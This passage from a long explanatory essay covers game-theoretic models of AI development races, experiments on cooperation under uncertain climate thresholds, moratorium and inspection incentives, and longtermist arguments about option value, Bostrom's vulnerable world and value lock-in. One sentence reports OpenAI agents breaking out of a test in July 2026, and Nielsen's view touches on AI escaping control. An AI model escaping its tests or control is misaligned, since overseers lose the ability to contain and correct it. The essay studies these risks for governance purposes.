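| same as at the start | half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| three times as high | half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Continuing first makes a noticeable difference only when both are true, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points.

Gan also considers a regulator who promises that the monthly danger will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Without safety work, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. The regulator could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. One plan that would keep both is to spend a year on safety alone and then follow the original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can follow the path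 with an eighth of its computers and use the rest for safety. This plan requires safety research to be 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that productivity, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

These results rest on judgement, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan chose m so that a one-year pause with ordinary safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the drop that the AI Futures Project guessed for a stricter regime. Even if m were about fifty times smaller, a month's pause at the start of the scenario would still slightly reduce the danger, though perhaps not by enough to justify the delay.

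That is because Gan assumes that the first model is almost harmless compared with later ones. He also assumes, in his main case, that everything researchers learn from the first model will protect people from them. Researchers can partly check the second assumption now by developing safety methods on older models and measuring how well they work on newer ones.

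## Technology races and shared thresholds: what rivals do not know

A developer that slows down to study a danger may lose its lead to one that doesn't. The effect of uncertainty depends on what the rivals are uncertain about. Models and experiments suggest that rivals are sometimes more careful when they don't know each other's strength, but that when people don't know where a shared threshold lies, their cooperation to avoid crossing it tends to break down.

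### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

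A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, it would win about 55% of the time, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its chance of winning without a disaster would fall from 50% to 49.4%. Both teams therefore stay completely safe, and there is no risk of disaster.

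Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to take risks, while a weak team has more to gain from them. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 and, if it wins, has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. The average risk over all possible capabilities is 33%.

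If both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends only on the gap between them. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the laggard 1.2. The laggard gains nothing by losing, so it would give up all its precautions to win. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the laggard's capability were only 0.3, the leader could be completely safe and still win. Averaged over the capabilities the teams might have, the risk is 42%.

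The formulas give these results for other values:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowledge of the rival adds most to the danger when capabilities vary widely. A high risk requires both teams to be weak if knowledge is private, but only that they be close in capability if it is public. The chance that both are weak falls with the square of µ, which is faster than the chance that they are close. But when enmity is lower and capabilities vary less, as in the fourth row, public knowledge makes the race safer. Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the second row become 60%, 67% and 67%.

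Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which teams know nothing about their own ability was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which approach would work. That description fits less well now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as confident that his company knows how to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. If that confidence is justified, the last two columns are the relevant ones.

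### When luck can decide the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

They call m the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

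In the model, two states that are equally capable, know they are, and regard losing as no better than disaster will each choose a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. The chance of disaster is 50% when m is 4 and 90% when m is 20. Cutting corners isn't worthwhile in a race that depends mostly on luck, because it hardly improves the odds of winning.

If m stays at 4 but one state has a known lead of 1, the leader chooses complete safety. The laggard chooses a safety level of about 0.32 and wins 22% of the time, so the overall chance of disaster is only 15%. Disclosure can therefore reduce the danger if it shows that the rivals are far apart, or increase it if it shows that they are close.

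Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees victory. This confirms the earlier result for such races but reverses it for races in which luck matters more. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the switch comes when decisiveness, m, is 6. Even above that point, public knowledge does not always add much risk. For the same values of enmity and µ, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49.5% with either private or public knowledge. States that don't know even their own capability never face more risk than states that know only their own.

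Races become more dangerous if the loser also runs hazardous tests. Each side's precautions then slow only that side but protect its rival too. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum, states that know nothing about their capabilities may choose only half as much safety as they would if only the winner ran such tests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates improved, the American programme became faster and more secretive. Its leaders still did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

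Uncertainty about a rival also drove the missile race. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of the American build-up. But proof of a rival's ability could also spur competition. The Soviet Union publicly showed that it could compete when it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later.

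These cases show how the two effects might work, but they are weak tests of the model. The missile scare and the satellite race involved the same countries at the same time and used closely related rockets, so it is hard to attribute one to secrecy and the other to openness.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Countries may also have to cooperate to avoid crossing a threshold in nature, such as a level of warming that would melt an ice sheet. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. They had the students play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of its four versions. They did not mention the climate.

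Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but they could break their pledges.

In the second version, the loss was somewhere between €10 and €20. In the third, the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

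| What was uncertain | Average group contribution | Groups that made themselves safe |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| size of the loss | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| threshold | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| both | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

Four of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold contributed enough to have some chance of avoiding the loss. The highest chance was 20%, and all four groups suffered the loss when the wheel stopped.

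The results follow from each player's incentive to contribute. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 135 chips, the tenth player's 15 chips determine whether everyone is safe. Keeping them would save that player €5.25, after subtracting the lost €0.05 payments, but would bring the €15 loss. For a player who cares only about the average result, a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20 is no different from a loss of exactly €15.

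When the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each of the ten players, on top of the usual €0.05, so the group gains €2 per chip. But an expensive chip costs its contributor €1 and returns only €0.20 to that player. The players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by withholding the expensive chips whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed fully.

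The uncertainty also affected whether players kept their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged. These players had often used their pledges to encourage others to contribute.

### How precisely people must know the threshold

In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much the players knew about the threshold. Their theory says that players can sustain full cooperation if

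loss ≥ (cost of an expensive chip − its direct benefit to the player) × width of the uncertain range

With a loss of €15 and a net cost of €0.95 per chip, cooperation should hold only if the range of possible thresholds is at most 15.8 chips wide. It should therefore hold if the range is 145 to 155, but fail if it is 140 to 160.

| Where the threshold could be | Value to a player of one more chip in that range | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Results for ten groups |
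|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | not applicable | 98% | 8 avoided disaster |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 80% | 4 were certain to avoid disaster; the others had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 55% | none avoided disaster |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 46% | none avoided disaster |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 18% | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups. The other rows show that better science may do little for cooperation until its estimates are very precise. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would have removed most of the uncertainty, but every group would still have failed.

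By the same formula, if the loss were €95 instead of €15, players could sustain full cooperation even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The experiments did not test larger losses, but Barrett had argued in an earlier theoretical paper that when avoiding a catastrophe is worth enough to each country, the threat of it enforces the agreement. A large loss still doesn't guarantee cooperation. If nobody else contributes, one player can't prevent the disaster and has no reason to try, so players must also trust one another to contribute.

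According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate less when a threshold is uncertain than when they know it, but more than when there is no threshold. A vague warning of disaster may therefore be useful even if it doesn't persuade people to do enough to prevent it.

When scientists cannot locate the threshold precisely, governments can change the incentives in other ways. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This gave a country a reason to join even if its own emissions would have made little difference to the ozone layer.

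### Falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a simulated race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize.

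Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, which could make a winner lose everything earned in the game. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. When a player had chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

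The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's opening move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further behind was associated with slightly lower odds of choosing Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns after seeing that their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

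The experiment doesn't show whether disclosure is dangerous, because every player could see the rival's position and previous choice. It also left out the most important feature of a catastrophic race, harm to others, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. But it suggests that a developer's visible behaviour matters as well as its capability, because a rival that sees it cutting corners may do the same.

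### Could self-interest support a moratorium?

People who want their country to win the AI race often describe the choice between racing and holding back as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against this view, illustrate it with payoffs for two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

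Those payoffs assume that winning is worth the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if losing control of AI could be much worse than losing the race. Their model concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant mental work. Two states each choose to pause for maximum safety or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the states' capabilities, the advantage of winning, the harm a catastrophe would do and how uncertain the technology is.

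In a simplified version with two equal states, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both states pause, they develop the technology safely and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, and it is certain to win but has a 15% risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone is therefore attractive only if C is below about 2.3. Above that, each state prefers a mutual pause to racing alone. But if one expects the other to race, it will race too, because the danger will exist anyway and racing at least gives it a chance of winning.

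If the technology is less predictable, so that a state racing alone would win only 70% of the time, a mutual pause becomes stable once C is above about 0.9. If C is above about 2.8, pausing is better even when the rival races, because the danger added by a second racer outweighs the benefit of joining the race. Uncertainty about who would win therefore makes restraint easier, as it does in the model with luck.

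Roussel and colleagues call it "Preemption" when both states race and "Safe Harmony" when both pause whatever the other does. In between is "Trust", where each will pause if it expects the other to. When the states are unequal, there is also "Subversion", where a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

They conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. That is correct on their assumptions, but it does little to show whether states are now in that position. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of experts. If the risk were 5%, the loss from catastrophe in the first example would have to exceed 9 instead of 2.3. Governments would also have to believe the danger was that serious. The paper cites polls and open letters as signs that concern is growing, but these are indirect evidence of what governments believe. The paper is an unreviewed preprint,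 and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be built safely.

### From student games to governments

The success rates in the threshold experiments should not be applied to treaties. A student who misjudged the game lost a few euros, and all the players had the same resources and the same amount to lose, while countries differ in both. Negotiators can also bargain face to face for years, but the students could only exchange numbers. People in other experiments have cooperated more when they could talk in person, so governments might do better than the students.

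Governments have a harder task in another respect, because no one can give odds for most real thresholds. The students faced risk in Knight's narrow sense, since they knew that every threshold between 100 and 200 was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some experiments found worse results when players didn't know the odds, while others found no significant difference.

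The games are more useful as tests of incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted where cooperation would collapse, and it collapsed there. If a country would give up far more by helping to avoid a disaster than it would gain in safety, its ministers will face the same problem as the students did, unless a treaty or a sense of duty changes their choice.

The race models have not been tested in a comparable way. They show that disclosure may increase danger, but nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness in the competition between AI laboratories. The models assume a single prize, whereas laboratories earn money along the way and can catch up after losing a lead. A small lead may therefore matter less than in the models, which would weaken the case for secrecy.

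### Inspection in a close race

An agreement to slow down requires a way to check that others are keeping to it. Nuclear inspectors could count warheads, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. To check that a laboratory had stopped training stronger models, an inspector would probably need to examine its computers and some of its results. The inspection could also show a rival how close the race was. If the agreement then failed, both sides might compete harder than before.

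Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and without trust two states that would both prefer to pause may end up racing. Rivals who cannot see each other's capabilities may also wrongly believe they are behind, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles.

The first race model can show how likely an agreement must be to hold for disclosure to be justified. In the two-team example, disclosure raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If it also makes possible an agreement under which both teams are completely safe, disclosure reduces the overall risk when the agreement has more than a 20% chance of holding. If µ is 4 instead of 2, disclosure raises the risk from 8% to 23%, and the agreement must have more than about a 64% chance of holding. Disclosure is therefore easier to justify when the risk under secrecy is already high.

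The laggard must also have a reason to agree, because it would be certain to lose a completely safe race in which luck played no part. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader would have to choose carefully what to share. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a discovery that helped it catch up could start the race that the pact was meant to prevent.

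Disclosure can be dangerous even when it reveals a wide gap between rivals. The race models predict that the side that is behind will often stop competing, but they leave out the possibility of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country might attack to stop a rival from acquiring AI powerful enough to dominate it. Proof that the rival was far ahead could make such an attack more tempting.

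A neutral inspector could reduce these dangers by reporting only whether each side was keeping to the agreement, not how capable its systems were. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and a laboratory might still worry about leaks. But AI companies already reveal much about their abilities by selling their models, so rivals would learn less from an inspection than they would in a contest between secret weapons programmes. The most sensitive information would be about unreleased models.

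## The long-term future: keeping options open or closing off dangerous inventions

An agreement between two rivals covers one technology, usually for a few years, but some philosophers ask what humanity as a whole should do over the coming centuries, as people keep inventing things and changing their minds about what they value. One proposal is to keep the future open until people know better what kind of future they want. Another is to close off dangerous inventions, because unrestricted invention may sooner or later produce one that civilisation can't survive. Nick Bostrom, who founded the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made influential arguments for both.

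### Leaving the decision until later

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom argued that people who are deeply unsure of humanity's ultimate aims should see great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, the ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability, so preventing one makes sense even to someone who can't say what a good future would look like.

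Toby Ord turned this into a plan in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then spend a "long reflection" debating what kinds of future are best, and would avoid major irreversible steps until they had a good answer. Ord thought even centuries of delay would be short compared with how long humanity could last.

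The philosopher William MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, has since proposed a broader goal. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses the title word for any state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would have very little catastrophic risk, could avoid war, and would hold debates in which better arguments tend to win. MacAskill is wary of designing a perfect society now, because many of earlier generations' utopias look appalling today. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, he argued that errors nobody can yet see could become permanent if we lock in today's best guesses.

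### Popper and Deutsch on correcting errors

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, defended openness without imagining a period of reflection. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which is unpredictable for the reason Dupuy later gave.

Popper had already drawn the political lesson in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Since any ruler will make mistakes, he thought people should ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage and citizens can remove them without bloodshed, rather than ask who is wise enough to rule. He favoured "piecemeal engineering", reforms small enough to learn from and reverse, over rebuilding society from a blueprint.

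The physicist David Deutsch applied this thinking to survival in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that long-range forecasts tend to be pessimistic because people can extrapolate today's problems but can't foresee the knowledge that will solve them. A society that avoids new things still faces unknown dangers, and has less wealth and knowledge to deal with them. Deutsch therefore thought it safer to pursue rapid discovery and protect the means of correcting errors. This resembles Wildavsky's case for trial and error, but Deutsch gives more weight to criticism of ideas, which can expose a mistake before it harms anyone.

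MacAskill likes much about the piecemeal approach but doubts that it is enough for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems could appear at once. People would have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for cooperation, and he thinks they can't make that choice without some idea of where society should be heading.

A more basic difficulty is that people can correct an error only if they survive it. Even if Deutsch is right that every danger has a solution, people might not find it in time.

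### An urn with a black ball in it

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom put down to luck rather than care. They also can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent what they have discovered.

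Bostrom's main example begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require materials that only a large industrial programme could produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Cities would probably not have lasted long, because somebody would have set off an explosion.

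Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such devastation would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

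The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Bostrom described four ways in which a technology could lead to disaster under these conditions.

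| Bostrom's label | His example | Why disaster follows | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | "easy nukes" | a few people want mass destruction and can now cause it | preventive policing |
| Type 2a | a "safe first strike" | powerful states can gain by attacking first | global governance |
| Type 2b | much worse global warming | very many people each gain from doing a little harm | global governance |
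| Type 0 | an experiment that creates dangerous strangelets | nobody recognises the danger in time | more careful checking beforehand |

Bostrom also considered changing people's motives and restricting technology in general, but neither looks reliable. Suppose a million people could make the weapon and one in 100,000 of them, or ten people, would use it. A reform that changed the motives of nine of them would still leave one who would use it. A general restriction on research would have to hold in every country, which itself requires a good deal of global governance.

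Bostrom therefore concentrated on policing and governance. In his most extreme version, the "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" that records sound and video, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene before anyone can finish a weapon. He argued that a vulnerable world would give people a reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance, but he accepted that other reasons could outweigh it and didn't recommend building the panopticon.

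### What the urn leaves out

The fact that people have not yet drawn a black ball is weak evidence that the urn contains none. If each major invention had a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, people would still have a 37% chance of drawing 1,000 without finding one. The next 1,000 would then carry a 63% chance of disaster. The evidence is also weak because, as with the colliders, only survivors can examine the record.

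The urn is also misleading because a ball's colour can depend on which balls people have already drawn. An easy method of making a deadly virus is much less dangerous in a society that can produce a vaccine within days. Bostrom accepted that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. This supports what he calls differential technological development, in which people speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. It also partly supports Deutsch's view, since new knowledge closes vulnerabilities.

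But somebody has to recognise the dangerous technologies in advance. Biologists could do this for mirror bacteria because they could describe the organism decades before anyone could build it. Dangers are much harder to recognise in basic research, because Popper's argument that future discoveries cannot be predicted applies to harmful ones, such as weapons, as much as to useful ones, such as cures.

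AI could also change how quickly people invent new technologies. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it would provide and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than the chance that the AI itself escapes control. If he is right, an AI that always obeyed its users could still provide one of them with a black-ball technology.

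### Control that later people can't remove

A world government strong enough to stop every dangerous invention would probably be strong enough to stop anyone from replacing it. If its rulers were bad or simply mistaken, people could no longer use Popper's remedy of removing them, and the government could become locked in.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, argues that a future regime could last even though every empire so far has fallen. It compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. Regimes have changed partly because rulers died, children rejected their parents' values, and rivals invaded, and MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all these causes. A world government could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and consult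 the original whenever a later version seemed to drift.

The rulers wouldn't need to achieve this at once. If they were secure for ten years, they could use the time to become secure for another 20, and then for 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A short first term therefore doesn't guarantee that an emergency government is safe.

His argument assumes that engineers will learn to make an AI system keep a chosen goal indefinitely. Nobody can do that now, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 show that it may be far off. But the motive for lock-in has historical precedents, such as the crusade that Pope Innocent III began against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

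Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, illustrates the trade-off between survival and control with a hypothetical case. Small terrorist groups have acquired the means to kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance this century that one will. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If surviving without the world government is worth 1, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which considers only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would recommend accepting the world government, the worse option.

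The result depends heavily on the phrase "at all future times". Suppose the government might give up its powers once the danger had passed, and that a temporary loss hardly matters beside a very long future. Creating the government is then worthwhile if

chance that control becomes permanent < extinction risk removed / share of value lost if it does

| Share of future value lost if control becomes permanent | Acceptable chance of permanence, if control removes a 1% extinction risk | Acceptable chance, if it removes a 10% risk |
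|---|---|---|
| 5% | below 20% | any |
| 50% | below 2% | below 20% |
| 90% | below 1.1% | below 11% |

These figures explain much of the disagreement. In Bostrom's hypothetical world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, disaster is almost certain without strict control, so even a dangerous government could be worth having. If the risk of disaster is 1%, people should accept a government that might become a permanent tyranny only if they are very confident that they could remove it.

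A defender of Bostrom's rule could answer that the 5% loss wouldn't last. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might drift towards the best possible course over time. If so, survival would be nearly all that mattered. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. Even without a dictator, groups with different values could divide the resources of space, leaving a future that was partly good and partly wasted.

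MacAskill's own proposals raise a similar problem. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objects that MacAskill wants civilisation to create a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. MacAskill had admitted something like this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he described the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Ord's long reflection has the same difficulty, because somebody would have to be able to stop any group that would rather settle other stars than continue the debate.

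### Who would use the option?

Bostrom's argument for keeping the future open assumes that later people would use their freedom well. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from S. T. Rozendal's 2019 master's thesis, objects that humanity could change a bad course only if it were both able and motivated to. A humanity with enough power, wisdom and coordination to change course would probably not have taken a bad one. In the futures people fear most, the rulers are powerful but unwise, and they would not use the option to change course.

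Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If nobody can ever stop a bad future, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If people would always stop a bad one, the expected value is 7, so the option to stop is worth 3. But if only one bad future in ten has rulers who are able and willing to stop it, the option is worth 0.3. Rozendal adds that a small group could also end a future that was going well. If this happened in 5% of good futures, it would reduce the expected value by 0.35, and people would be slightly better off without the option.

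*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same objection on behalf of people who worry most about suffering on an astronomical scale. It quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who thinks most of that suffering would come from futures that pass a point of no return by accident, before compassionate people have any control. Gloor still gives option value some weight, because later generations will know more and even a careful, well-meaning civilisation might have dangers left to reduce.

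The objection is convincing against the idea that survival alone gives humanity a valuable choice, but much weaker against efforts to improve people's ability to choose. Bostrom had called for humanity to have great powers and be inclined to use them wisely, and preventing extinction secures only the powers.

Popper's approach also helps here because it doesn't require rulers to want to change course. Voters can remove a government that is satisfied with its own policies, but only while elections still work, so a society has to build and protect such institutions before it needs them.

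### How long can the future stay open?

A long reflection can also be dangerous because it takes time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition, so it grows with the time spent there. Asteroid strikes and war among nuclear-armed countries are examples. A transition risk, which he called a "step risk", comes from making a change and ends once the change is complete. Making the change faster doesn't necessarily reduce the risk in proportion, just as crossing a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

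For transition risks, a long open period gives people more time to prepare. For state risks, it prolongs the exposure. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of surviving the whole period is:

| Yearly risk of existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

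Natural dangers alone would leave humanity plenty of time to reflect on its future. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of extinction from them is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 1% over 10,000 years. Human-made dangers limit that time. If the risk were one in 1,000 a year, humanity would probably not survive a millennium of reflection to act on its conclusions. Ord was therefore right to put existential security before the long reflection.

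### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Someone worried about dangerous inventions might expect slower progress to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, two economists, argue that for state risks the opposite is often true. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on a society's level of technology, and the society passes through each level once:

total risk = sum of (yearly risk at each level × years spent there)

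chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

Suppose a society has to pass through three levels, with yearly risks of catastrophe of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1%, before it reaches one that is almost perfectly safe. If it spends 50 years at each level, the yearly risks add up to 0.2 and its chance of survival is 82%. If it moves twice as fast, they add up to 0.1 and its chance is 90%. If it stops forever at any of the three levels, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

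Faster growth looks worse to people living at the time. In the first 50 years, the fast society reaches the most dangerous level and builds up a total risk of 0.075, compared with 0.05 for the slow one. The fast society benefits only because it reaches safety sooner.

If technology never reaches a safe level, disaster is certain with or without a temporary burst of growth. The argument for speed therefore holds only if there is reason to expect the yearly risk to eventually fall fast enough for the total risk over time to be finite.

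It also assumes that growth speeds up dangerous and protective developments equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where growth doesn't do this. The yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, t is time, and dividing by (1 + t)² represents safeguards that improve over time however fast technology grows. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Treaties and public debate may take about as long however fast inventors work, and if so, faster invention could be very dangerous.

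### Safety as a luxury

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, every advance makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing about it, but a government can give up some consumption to make the world safer. A poor society urgently needs extra consumption, so it accepts the risk. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and then falls. The economists call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

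Survival in this model requires γ to be above 1. As in Gollier and colleagues' model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 or less, people value extra consumption so much that they never reduce the yearly risk fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. This model also requires that a society could lower the risk by holding its consumption steady and spending all the gains from progress on safety.

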